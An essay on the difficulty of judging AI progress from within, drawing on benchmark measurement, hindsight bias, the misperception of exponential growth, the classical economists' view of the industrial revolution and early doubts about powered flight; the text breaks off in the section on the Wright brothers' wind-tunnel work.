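# Judging a Fast-Changing Technology from Within: What Past Predictions Say about Trusting Present Views of AI

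## Why a technology is hard to judge while it is changing

Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do in the future and what will follow from its use. Engineers, investors and governments do it formally, and everyone else does it informally when choosing a trade to learn or a machine to buy. They all have to decide early, without the knowledge later historians have of how the technology turned out.

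Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current example. Its best-known products are large language models, computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks by using other programs. They change so fast that a careful description of one can go out of date within months, and people who use the same products disagree widely about how significant they are. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people are answering different questions that are worded the same way.

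### Level, rate and importance

Someone who asks how good AI is may want to know its level (what the systems can do now), its rate of improvement, or its importance (how much difference it will make to work, wealth or safety). A technology can easily rate high on one of these and low on another. By 1970 the electric typewriter was excellent but had nearly stopped improving. Digital cameras in 1995 were expensive and took poor pictures, but they were getting better every year. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound but changed ordinary travel very little.

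A technology's current performance, its rate of improvement and its importance require different evidence. One good measurement can establish current performance, but a rate requires at least two measurements, made in the same way at different dates. Importance depends on prices, habits, laws and rival products, which tests of the technology don't measure.

Even an AI system's current level of ability is hard to establish. Researchers usually compare systems, especially frontier models (the most capable AI models available at a given date), using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. But a score depends on more than the model. It also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and computing time that testers use to draw out what a model can do, and on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The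 same model may fail a task in one harness and complete it in another, so a poor result may reflect a poor set-up. A good result can also mislead, for instance if the test questions were in the model's training data. Each test result is a snapshot, a measurement of what a technology can do at one date and in one configuration.

The rate of progress is also hard to judge because benchmarks saturate, which means the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. If one model scores 98% and a far better successor scores 99%, progress appears to have stopped because the test is too easy to measure the improvement. Some recent benchmarks have saturated in little more than a year.

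The common remark that today's AI will look primitive is a forecast, though it sounds like a judgement of how capable present systems are. It compares them with successors that do not exist yet, so anyone who makes it is predicting that progress will continue by enough to make the gap obvious, but not how fast. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, it grows tenfold in about thirteen months; if it doubles every four years, the same growth takes about thirteen years. Today's systems end up looking primitive in both cases, and because the remark gives no date, it can never be proved wrong.

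The prediction that a technology will soon look primitive can be false. An observer who said this of the new Boeing 747 in 1970 would have been wrong about speed, since airliners today cruise no faster, but right about fuel consumption and noise. To be testable, the prediction needs a measure, a threshold and a deadline. Even if it is true, present systems may still be important. The telegraph of the 1850s was crude by later standards, but it had already changed how news and prices travelled.

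### Descriptions that arrive late

The word "primitive" belongs to a class of descriptions that the philosopher Arthur Danto examined in 1962. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. In May 1618 this Chronicler could record that Protestant nobles in Prague had thrown the emperor's officials out of a castle window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun. The philosophical paper *What did Danto show?* explains that nobody in 1618 could have known the war would last thirty years. Danto called statements that describe one event by referring to a later one "narrative sentences". The philosopher Paul Roth concludes more generally that some statements true of a time cannot be known at that time, and that people then could not even have stated some of them.

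People often describe new technology in narrative sentences before the later events those sentences refer to have happened. "Breakthrough", "dead end", "early stage" and "bubble" all describe something by what came after it. Anyone who applies these words to a current system is guessing what will come next, often without noticing.

Danto's argument rules out less than it may seem to, since it allows both forecasts and measurements. The Chronicler's book for 1618 would contain the troops, the debts and the alliances, and a shrewd reader could have concluded from it that a long war was likely, and estimated the odds. Danto denies only that the reader could *know*. Similarly, if a model in a particular harness solved 40 problems out of 100 on a given day, that remains true whatever comes later, and so does the rate of improvement up to that day. But the Chronicler cannot record how important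 something is, because importance lies mostly in the consequences.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is close to a point of logic. To predict a discovery in full, a person would have to state its content, and would then already have made it. For example, a physicist who had predicted the theory of relativity in detail in 1890 would have discovered it.

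Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of future discoveries, but not predicting quantities. A battery maker whose cells have stored about 5% more energy per kilogram each year for a decade can reasonably forecast another 5% without knowing which change in the chemistry will produce it. This method, called trend extrapolation, assumes that the measured past rate of change will continue. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he limited his conclusion to history so far as it depends on new knowledge.

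Popper's argument still partly applies to AI forecasts, however, because AI progress depends on new knowledge. Anyone who extends an AI trend into the future assumes that ideas nobody can yet describe will keep arriving at about the same pace. Popper insisted for this sort of reason that a trend is not a law. It lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and a trend that has held for centuries may end within a decade. He added, in a passage that the website Farnam Street reprints, that watching one caterpillar, however closely, will not help anyone predict the butterfly. People who have watched other caterpillars do know what to expect, though, and that is the case for studying earlier technologies. How much they help depends on whether AI is similar enough to them, and there is no agreement about that.

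### Knowing the outcome

Earlier technologies are imperfect evidence because everyone now knows what became of them. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper, reports three experiments with students in Israel on how knowing an outcome affects judgement.

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four received a false report.

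Reading that an outcome had happened raised the probability readers gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who had read of a British victory gave it 57.2%. With the same facts, reading of a Gurka victory raised the probability students gave that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. For this war, the probabilities that the four groups gave to their own supposed outcomes add up to about 171%.

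Students also judged the relevance of facts differently depending on which side they believed had won. According to one sentence in the passage, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In the Hebrew version of the test, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this sentence at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11.

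Fischhoff next asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. In 13 of 16 cases, they still gave the outcome they had read about a higher probability than uninformed students did, and the difference averaged 9.2 percentage points. He then asked 94 others to guess how uninformed students had answered, and found the same error in 14 of 16 cases, with an average of 8.7 points. Anyone who reads a forecast from 1900 and wonders how its author could have missed what was coming is in the same position as those 94 students.

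People even misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people for the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Many events that people had originally rated very unlikely did take place, but they remembered giving such low ratings to almost none of them.

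Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was once you know it. Some of the shift may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence. A reader who learns that the Gurkas won may reasonably conclude that mountains matter more in war than he had thought. Fischhoff also conceded that nobody can say what the right probability for a unique war would be. The better evidence of bias is that students could not ignore the outcome when he asked them to.

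FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one successful replication and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias. Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded from one of the failures that the replicability of the original experiment is low. So the figure of 10.8 points should not be generalized far beyond the students who produced it, and there is some doubt about how reliably the effect appears. The usual precaution, a scored forecast, takes little effort in any case. Someone writes down a prediction in advance and later checks it against the outcome, so the prediction cannot shift in memory.

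### Misreading a steep curve

While a change is still under way, people also misjudge its speed. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. This growth is exponential, meaning that the index increases by the same proportion each year. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is 22,026 if the pattern continues. In experiments of this kind it was not unusual for two thirds of the subjects to give less than a tenth of the correct figure.

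Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, used a simple model to describe how people underestimate exponential growth. The true series is $y = e^{bx}$, where $x$ is the number of years and $b$ is the growth rate. People extend the series at a constant rate, but they use $\beta b$ instead of $b$, with $\beta$ typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, $b$ is 1, so the true growth factor is $e$, or about 2.72 a year. If $\beta$ is 0.2, people imagine a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. At that rate, the index would rise from 148 to about 400 in five years. Showing people more data points did not improve their guesses.

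The form of the question matters more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) inverted the series so that it fell (22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403), with 3 as the correct value five years later, and people made smaller errors. A similar gain appeared during the coronavirus epidemic. In the experiment behind *Intuition and exponential growth*, people who were told that cases were growing by 26% a day gave a median estimate of 15,000 for the eventual total, when the right answer was 999,253. Others were told that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median estimate was 256,000. This was too low by a factor of about four, compared with more than sixty for the first group.

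Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of subjects in one group and 91% in another expected other people to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. People also make this error when recalling the recent past. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* tried to recall the case numbers of the previous five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

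One objection to the pollution task is that its answer, 22,026, is correct only if the growth continues. A subject who says 400 may have made no arithmetic error and may simply doubt, sensibly, that pollution can rise another 149-fold in five years. This objection applies less to the epidemic questions, which stated the growth rate and produced errors just as large. The experiments show that people underestimate exponential growth where it exists, but not whether a given technology is growing exponentially or how long it will keep doing so. Epidemics level off, and a benchmark score cannot rise above 100%. The bias is therefore a reason to calculate growth instead of guessing it, but not a reason to expect the result to be large.

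### Who is well placed to judge, and when

Even the views of people close to a technology call for caution. In *The Certainty Trough*, Donald MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the builders of nuclear missile guidance systems, argued that confidence does not simply rise with closeness to a technology. In his account, the makers are fairly uncertain because they have seen it fail. People who rely on it or promote it without making it are the least uncertain, and outsiders, especially those who favour a rival, are the most uncertain. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the makers.

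Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, disputed the view that makers are right and everyone should defer to them. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at seeing the faults of their own models. She also found it hard to separate makers from users, because many groups contributed to each model. The boundary is blurred in AI too, because engineers who build a language model also work with it every day. Makers' advantage is also limited to judging a technology's current level of performance. A missile engineer knows how far a gyroscope drifts, but that gives him no special insight into whether missiles will keep the peace.

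Waiting until everyone can see a technology's effects also has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society can easily change a technology's course but doesn't know enough about the consequences to justify it. By the time the consequences are plain, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have planned its streets without regard to cars, but nobody had reason to worry about the smog they would cause. Sixty years later the smog was visible, but by then people had built houses, shops and workplaces that could be reached only by car.

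The Collingridge dilemma describes a tendency with exceptions. For example, governments took lead out of petrol after half a century of use. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse without great expense, so that a mistaken forecast does less harm. That seems sound for AI too, though it only helps if people notice the mistake while they can still reverse the decision.

### Lists of famous mistakes

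Collections of confident predictions that failed cannot show that experts always underrate new machines, though many people draw that conclusion from them. The compilers chose the predictions because they had failed, so the collections don't show how often experts are wrong. A list of fifty failures would look the same whether it was drawn from sixty predictions or fifty thousand.

The selection is also lopsided because hardly anybody quotes the people who correctly doubted a technology that later came to nothing. The historian R. H. Tawney, whom Fischhoff cites, similarly complained that historians emphasize the forces that won and push the ones that lost into the background. Some of the entries are not even genuine. The forecast that the world would need about five computers regularly appears in these lists, attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM, but no one has found a record of him making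 it.

Estimating how often forecasters go wrong requires a complete set of predictions made before the outcomes were known, like the hundred innovations that two forecasters listed in 1967. A single case can't show how common a failure was, but if the person judging the technology left a full account of what they saw and why they drew their conclusion, a later reader can find the step where the reasoning failed or the fact that was missing.

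## The British economists who did not see the industrial revolution

Between about 1760 and 1850, the industrial revolution turned Britain from a mainly farming country into one of factories, coal mines and railways. The leading economists of the time lived through part of it and wrote a great deal about growth, yet they expected growth to end. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus his essay on population in 1798, and David Ricardo his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1817. Ricardo's book included worked sums that let readers check his reasoning.

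### What they expected

Smith thought that a country's soil, climate and position set a limit to its wealth, which he called its "full complement of riches". A country that reached this limit could advance no further, and its wages and profits would probably both be very low. Economists later called this condition the stationary state. The historian E. A. Wrigley, in an article for VoxEU, quotes Smith's passage as a summary of the problem that all three economists saw. Smith gave no date for the stationary state and doubted that any country had reached it. He thought China had probably stood still for a long time, but that it might have grown richer under other laws.

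Malthus supposed that population, if unchecked, would double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by the same fixed amount in each such period. After 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and only ten times as much food. In practice, hunger, disease and late marriage would hold population down to the food supply. Higher wages would therefore lead to more children, and the extra workers would eventually bring wages down again. In *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter of a book on England's path to sustained growth, Wrigley concludes that none of the three men saw any reason why an economic expansion should leave most people better off.

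### Ricardo's argument for a limit

Ricardo started from the fact that the amount of land is fixed. A growing population needs more food, and since farmers are already using the best land, they must plough worse land or work their existing fields harder. Either way, each extra group of workers adds less food than the group before, which economists call diminishing returns. In the chapter *On Profits*, Ricardo supposed that ten men could grow 180 quarters of wheat on the best land (a quarter was eight bushels). Ten more men would add only 170 quarters, the next ten 160, and so on.

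The price of wheat has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, or nobody would farm that land. In Ricardo's example, the price rises just enough to offset the falling yield, so the crop grown by ten men on the worst land always sells for £720. Farmers on better land grow more, but landlords take the difference as rent. Every farmer who employs ten men therefore has £720 to divide between their wages and his profit.

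Wages rise with the price of wheat because workers have to eat. Ricardo assumed that each man's wage had to buy three quarters of wheat a year and £12 worth of other goods. If wheat costs $p$ pounds a quarter, the wage is $3p + 12$, and the farmer's profit is

$$720 - 10(3p + 12) = 600 - 30p.$$

The table gives Ricardo's results in decimal pounds, for a farmer with £3,000 of capital.

| Wheat grown by the last ten men (quarters) | Price per quarter | Wages of ten men | Farmer's profit | Rate of profit |
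|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | £4.00 | £240 | £480 | 16% |
| 170 | £4.23 | £247 | £473 | 15.7% |
| 160 | £4.50 | £255 | £465 | 15.5% |
| 150 | £4.80 | £264 | £456 | 15.2% |
| 140 | £5.14 | £274 | £446 | 14.8% |
| 36 | £20.00 | £720 | £0 | 0% |

Manufacturers must pay the higher wages too, and they can't raise their prices to compensate, so profits fall throughout the economy. Ricardo expected investment to stop long before profits reached zero, because the return would be too small to justify the trouble and risk. Employers would then need no additional workers, and population would stop growing. Almost all the country's output beyond wages would go to landlords and recipients of tithes and taxes.

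Ricardo said he had chosen his figures at random to illustrate the principle. He also recognized that better machinery and farming methods could make food cheaper, and wrote that such improvements checked the fall in profits "at repeated intervals". His conclusion therefore holds only if the pressure on land outpaces these improvements. He assumed that improvements would come only now and then, while the pressure would never let up. His argument failed because this assumption, which he had no measurements to support, was wrong.

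### How the forecast turned out

British national income rose nearly sevenfold in the eight decades after *The Wealth of Nations*, according to the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. Population nearly tripled over roughly the same period, so average income more than doubled. Ricardo had expected landlords to take most of the gains, but rent's share of national income fell from about 17% in 1801 to about 8% in 1861. Farming's share of national output fell from just under half to just under a fifth.

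Wrigley says the argument was correct for the kind of economy the three men knew, which he calls organic because nearly everything in it came from plants. Plants fed the workers and horses, and supplied cotton and timber directly and wool and leather through animals. Even metal depended on plants, because smelting used charcoal. Since plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight, the amount of land a country had limited its heat and mechanical power as well as its food. According to the VoxEU article, making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required woodland covering all of Britain.

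Coal removed this limit because it contains energy that plants stored over millions of years, and mining it uses very little farmland. At first people used it only for heat, in salt works, dye vats and houses. Iron makers needed decades of trial and error before they could use it, because its impurities spoiled the metal. The steam engine then turned heat into motion, so coal could also replace muscle.

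Wrigley's figures for England and Wales show how far this had gone before the economists wrote. Coal supplied about 11% of all energy in the 1560s, half in the first decade of the eighteenth century and 61% in the 1750s. By the first decade of the nineteenth century, shortly before Ricardo's book, it supplied 79%, and by the 1850s 92%. The trade was easy to see, since by the end of the seventeenth century about half the merchant navy's tonnage carried coal from the Tyne to London and along the east coast.

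But neither Smith nor anyone else in 1776 could have produced Wrigley's figures for the share of energy that came from coal. The figures measure firewood, oats, wind and coal in a single unit, and physicists did not establish energy as one measurable quantity until the 1840s and 1850s. Wrigley also knew, in hindsight, which facts would turn out to matter.

Coal is only part of the explanation. It could not supply food or fibre, and Britain also escaped the limits of its own land by using land elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that raw cotton imports rose from 26 million pounds by weight a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Enslaved people in America grew much of this cotton. Coal also does not explain the timing, because it already supplied half of England's energy by about 1700, generations before growth sped up.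 But Wrigley mainly asks why growth did not stop as earlier expansions had, and coal explains that much better than it explains why growth began.

### Whether anyone could have measured it

Later historians have concluded that growth was slower than people once thought. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued in 1992 that older estimates gave too much weight to a few fast-growing industries such as cotton. Their figures imply that income per head grew by only about half a per cent a year in the decades around 1800. In a 2015 history of British growth since 1270, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues also describe a gradual rise with no take-off.

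At 0.5% a year, income per head rises about 22% in forty years and takes about 139 years to double. Harvests made this rise harder to notice because they moved income up and down every year. Suppose, for illustration, that they moved income around its trend with a standard deviation of 4%, independently each year. Income would then fall in about 46% of years, and after a decade of growth it would still be lower than at the start nearly one time in five. Someone comparing two single years would need them to be more than twenty years apart for growth to reliably outweigh the effect of harvests.

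Britain held its first census in 1801 and did not publish official estimates of national income until 1941. Earlier estimates would have helped less than one might expect. Even with an exact figure for every year, a statistician in this example would need about 15 years of data to be reasonably sure that income was growing at all. Showing that growth had risen from 0.3% to 0.5% a year would take about 34 years of data on each side of the change. If growth had risen by that much in 1780, a statistician with perfect data could not have confirmed it until about 1814.

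In Book II of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith advised comparing a country at dates some distance apart, because progress is often too gradual to notice over short periods. The decline of one trade or district can also make people suspect that the whole country is decaying. He said that few people doubted England had grown much richer since 1660, yet five years had seldom passed in that time without some book or pamphlet claiming to prove that the nation's wealth was fast declining. He added that many of these works were by honest and intelligent people.

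Change was much easier to see in a single industry. Acemoglu and Johnson cite estimates that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with the spinning machine of 1780 and 300 hours by about 1795. But cotton made up only about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s, so even 10% annual growth in the industry would have added just a tenth of a percentage point to national growth. By 1811–13 cotton's share had reached 7 to 8%.

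A visitor to a cotton mill in 1790 could therefore have learned more about the future than someone reading the nation's accounts. He would still have had to guess that the change would spread beyond cotton, and booms in one trade often stay there. Looking at workers' pay would have helped him little. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from imperfect data that average real wages were largely flat from the end of the eighteenth century to 1820. Ricardo's expectation that workers would gain little fitted what was happening around him.

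### When the name spread

People were slow to name the change. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote of *la révolution industrielle* in 1837, though Brewminate's *A History of the Industrial Revolution* credits the phrase to his brother, the revolutionary Louis-Auguste Blanqui. Friedrich Engels used the term in his 1845 book on the English working class, but he wrote in German, and no English translation appeared until 1887. John Stuart Mill used it in English in 1848. The historian Arnold Toynbee made it popular with lectures published in 1884, just after his death, as the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Industrial Revolution* page notes.

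In *The classical economists*, Wrigley treats the late spread of the name "industrial revolution" as indirect evidence that contemporaries had not grasped what was happening. This evidence is fairly weak because people can discuss a change for decades before they agree on what to call it. According to the Open University, the recent growth of cotton mills already fascinated the public in the 1780s. Brewminate quotes the critic Raymond Williams, who found that the writings of Robert Southey and Robert Owen between 1811 and 1818 contained a clear idea of a new social order based on industry. Owen, who managed cotton mills, was writing in the same years as Ricardo.

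Even so, people could notice the mills without expecting endless growth. Kennedy (2001), in *Hands hidden, change unseen*, reviews a book in which Emma Rothschild tries to see the period from 1770 to 1820 as Smith and the French philosopher Condorcet saw it. The French Revolution appears on the book's second page, but the industrial revolution does not appear until page 44, and then only in passing. Kennedy thinks this reflects how things looked at the time, when political upheaval was obvious and economic upheaval was almost invisible.

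Some historians think the name "industrial revolution" exaggerates what happened. Katigbak's *The mythic and etymological origins of “The Industrial Revolution”* cites a 1982 article by Rondo Cameron that called the name a misnomer. O’Brien's *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* describes the events as an "unexceptional discontinuity" in the history of an island with good natural resources. O’Brien accepts that growth in income per head accelerated, but objects to treating Britain as the model for every other country. Pat Hudson and Maxine Berg disagree with historians who play down the change, arguing that slow average growth can hide radical change in particular industries and places.

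If growth was as slow as the newer estimates suggest, the economists described the economy of their own time fairly well, and their mistake was smaller than people usually suppose. They were wrong to rule out that growth could continue and speed up, which slow growth in 1817 gave them no reason to do.

### What some contemporaries did see

Smith saw more than the stationary-state passage suggests. He traced England's progress from Julius Caesar's invasion to his own day and noted that its wealth had grown faster and faster since Henry VIII. He also understood compound growth, arguing that if England had spent less on wars, each year's increase would have enlarged the next, and it was hard to imagine how rich the country might have become. Wrigley replies that all three economists knew about the growth of the previous two centuries and still denied that it could go on indefinitely. The two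 readings are compatible because Smith set the limit far off and said little about when it would arrive, so he could still be hopeful about the coming century.

The mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating machines, came closer to recognizing the importance of coal. He toured factories and described what he learned in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Smelting copper took so much fuel that ships carried the ore from Cornwall to the Welsh coalfields, he explained, and returned with coal for the steam engines that drained the Cornish mines. He wrote that steam had in effect added millions of hands to Britain's population. He knew that coal might run out, but expected science to find other sources of power, and suggested the natural heat of Iceland. However, he was writing fifteen years after Ricardo's book and had seen far more steam power at work.

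Ricardo did change his mind about machines. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Experience with spinning supported him, since cheap machine-made yarn had created so much work for weavers that displaced spinners soon found jobs. Two years later, in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of his *Principles*, he admitted that he had been wrong to assume that a society's gross income always rose when its net income did. By net income he meant profits and rents, and by gross income everything the country produced, including what its workers lived on.

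Ricardo's example was a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and gets back £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, for a profit of £2,000. One year he has half his men build a machine, so he ends the year with £7,500 worth of necessities and a machine worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left to pay workers, so more than half of them lose their jobs although he is no poorer. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted this as one of only two cases in which machinery could lower the general rate of wages.

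Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. The number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820. Weekly earnings of hand-loom weavers fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and this time no neighbouring trade was growing fast enough to absorb the weavers. Ricardo had entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee that heard evidence about the poor. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, which suggests that events rather than theory persuaded him. But nobody has found a statement from Ricardo that confirms this, and some historians think he still expected machinery to increase the demand for labour in the long run.

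Ricardo changed his mind about machines but not about the limits to growth. The 1821 edition of his *Principles* still contained the chapter on profits, in which he argued that better machinery could only delay the end of growth.

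## Powered flight, 1901 to 1908: expert doubt and an unnoticed success

On 17 December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, made four flights in a powered aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Well-known scientists and engineers had recently explained in print why such a machine was unlikely or impossible, and most people did not believe in it until 1908. The leading critic of flight relied on a law of geometry that anyone could check, whereas Ricardo had made up his figures to illustrate a principle. The critic did his arithmetic correctly but started from wrong assumptions.

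### Newcomb's scaling argument

That critic was Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his time. His article *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901, compares two imaginary flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine has eight times the volume, and therefore eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect.

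Newcomb returned to the argument in another magazine, the Independent, on 22 October 1903, and combined the two articles in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). There he imagined that an inventor had built a flyer small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry one button. A copy twice the size might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four. He gave no weights, but if the copy carries three buttons, the original must weigh a quarter as much as a button. The table continues the calculation from that weight, with all weights measured in buttons.

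| Size of machine | Weight its wings can support | Weight of machine | Load it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 0 |

These figures assume that every copy flies at the same speed. At that speed, a copy five times as large can barely lift itself, and a larger one can't leave the ground. But a wing's lift grows with its area and with the square of its speed, so a machine $s$ times as large can support $s^3$ times the weight if it flies $\sqrt{s}$ times as fast. At 2.24 times the original speed, the machine in the last row could carry 125 buttons. Newcomb himself explained earlier in the same chapter that a tilted plane could bear any required weight if it moved fast enough.

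Flying faster takes more power. If air resistance stays the same fraction of the weight, the power needed grows as $s^3 \times \sqrt{s} = s^{3.5}$. The machine five times as large then needs 280 times the power for 125 times the weight, or 2.24 times as much power per pound. Newcomb's law therefore allowed for large flying machines if they had strong, light frames and engines that were powerful for their weight. Whether anyone could build those was a practical question.

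The law also applied only if the larger machine copied the smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change the design as the machine grew. Newcomb accepted this and limited his law to machines "on the same model throughout", but he did not change his conclusion. The Wrights had run into this law in childhood, and as adults they changed the design. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they recalled building larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter as boys and finding that the larger ones flew worse.

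In 1901 Newcomb said that a man-carrying machine might be possible with a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. That sheet would have had an area of 400 square metres, while the wings the Wrights flew with in 1903 had about 47 and were made of cotton cloth over a wire-braced wooden frame. Newcomb had also assumed flat wings. The engineer Chanute reported in *Chanute Experiments* that the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal found that curved wings gave three to seven times the support of flat ones at small angles.

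The Wrights' aeroplane weighed about 339 kilograms and its petrol engine gave about 12 horsepower, or about 28 kilograms per horsepower. In a later statement, translated in Early French Flight (2017), they denied that flight had needed to wait for light engines. They said that a good aeroplane could carry 30 kilograms per horsepower and that engines designed fifty years earlier would have been good enough. This was easier to say once they had efficient wings and propellers, which nobody had fifty years earlier.

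The scaling law still limits aircraft. The Boeing 747 of 1970 carried about ninety times as much weight per square metre of wing as the Wrights' machine, so it had to fly much faster to stay up.

### Other reasons for doubt

Newcomb also asked how a pilot could ever land, since speed alone held him up and he would fall "a dead mass" once he stopped. He doubted that any inventor had even put an answer on paper, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). On this point he had overlooked published evidence. Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides in the 1890s and landed without an engine almost every time, and Chanute had written about gliding in McClure's more than a year before the magazine carried Newcomb's first article.

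Newcomb read other evidence differently from the Wrights. In the 1890s the inventor Hiram Maxim had built a huge steam-powered machine that lifted itself off its rails. Maxim did not continue, and Newcomb took this as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. Wilbur Wright discussed a machine of this kind, weighing 8,000 pounds, in a 1901 lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. He thought it had proved that wings and engines were already good enough, and that it had crashed because its operators could not balance and steer it. He said the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved that problem.

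Newcomb left room for new discoveries, such as a much stronger material or a way to control gravity. He also sensibly pointed out that past wonders do not prove that everything is possible. But in the 1906 book, published the year after Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles, he called the case against long flights with known materials and forces as complete as any physical proof could be.

In the North American Review of December 1901, George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, called confident predictions of success in flight "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd". He relied largely on the long record of failure, which was good evidence that flight was difficult but not that an attempt using better methods would fail.

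The most famous failure came on 7 October 1903. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had spent $50,000 of the US Army's money on a full-sized aeroplane, and it fell into the Potomac River as soon as his assistants launched it. Two days later the New York Times mocked him in *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its reasoning was that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve flight, and one with no wings ten thousand, so engineers, who had to work with passive material, might need one to ten million. People now often quote this joke as a forecast. The article's serious argument was that builders can never make a machine exactly as mathematicians calculate it, and that flight probably leaves too little room for error.

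Langley's launch failed again in December. The Times then urged him to stop wasting his time, in an editorial that Futility Closet dates to a week before the Wrights flew. Both editorials treated one machine's failure as evidence about all flying machines, and people make the same inference from failed tests of AI. Langley's trouble scaling up his design gives Newcomb some support. A steam-powered model of Langley's had flown more than half a mile in 1896, but the full-sized machine was largely an enlargement of such models, and many engineers have since judged its frame too weak. The model's flight was also evidence against Newcomb, who wrote five years later that the first successful flyer would carry only an insect.

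Some people were more hopeful. In October 1902, a Spectator reviewer wrote in *Human Flight* that many thought the problem was close to being solved.

### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

The Wrights had doubts too. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, which like all such lists includes only failed predictions, quotes Wilbur as saying he told Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. Aviation Quotations traces the remark to a speech he gave at the Aéro Club de France on 5 November 1908. The speech is good evidence of what he remembered, but weaker evidence of what he said in 1901, because he was recalling a private conversation seven years later and by then the story made an audience laugh.

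Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another version, in which Wilbur wrote that he had predicted men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so this is much the same as fifty years. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and *Time* repeats that version as Wilbur's actual prediction. Fischhoff found that people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, but this one became less accurate with retelling.

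No version of the remark dates from 1901, so the exact words are uncertain, but the discouragement is easy to believe. Wilbur considered that summer's experiments a failure because the wings produced less lift than he expected, even though the glider had gone 389 feet and Chanute, who was there, told the brothers that nobody had ever had better results.

### What the wind tunnel corrected

The Wrights calculated lift with a standard formula:

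$$L = k \times S \times V^2 \times C$$

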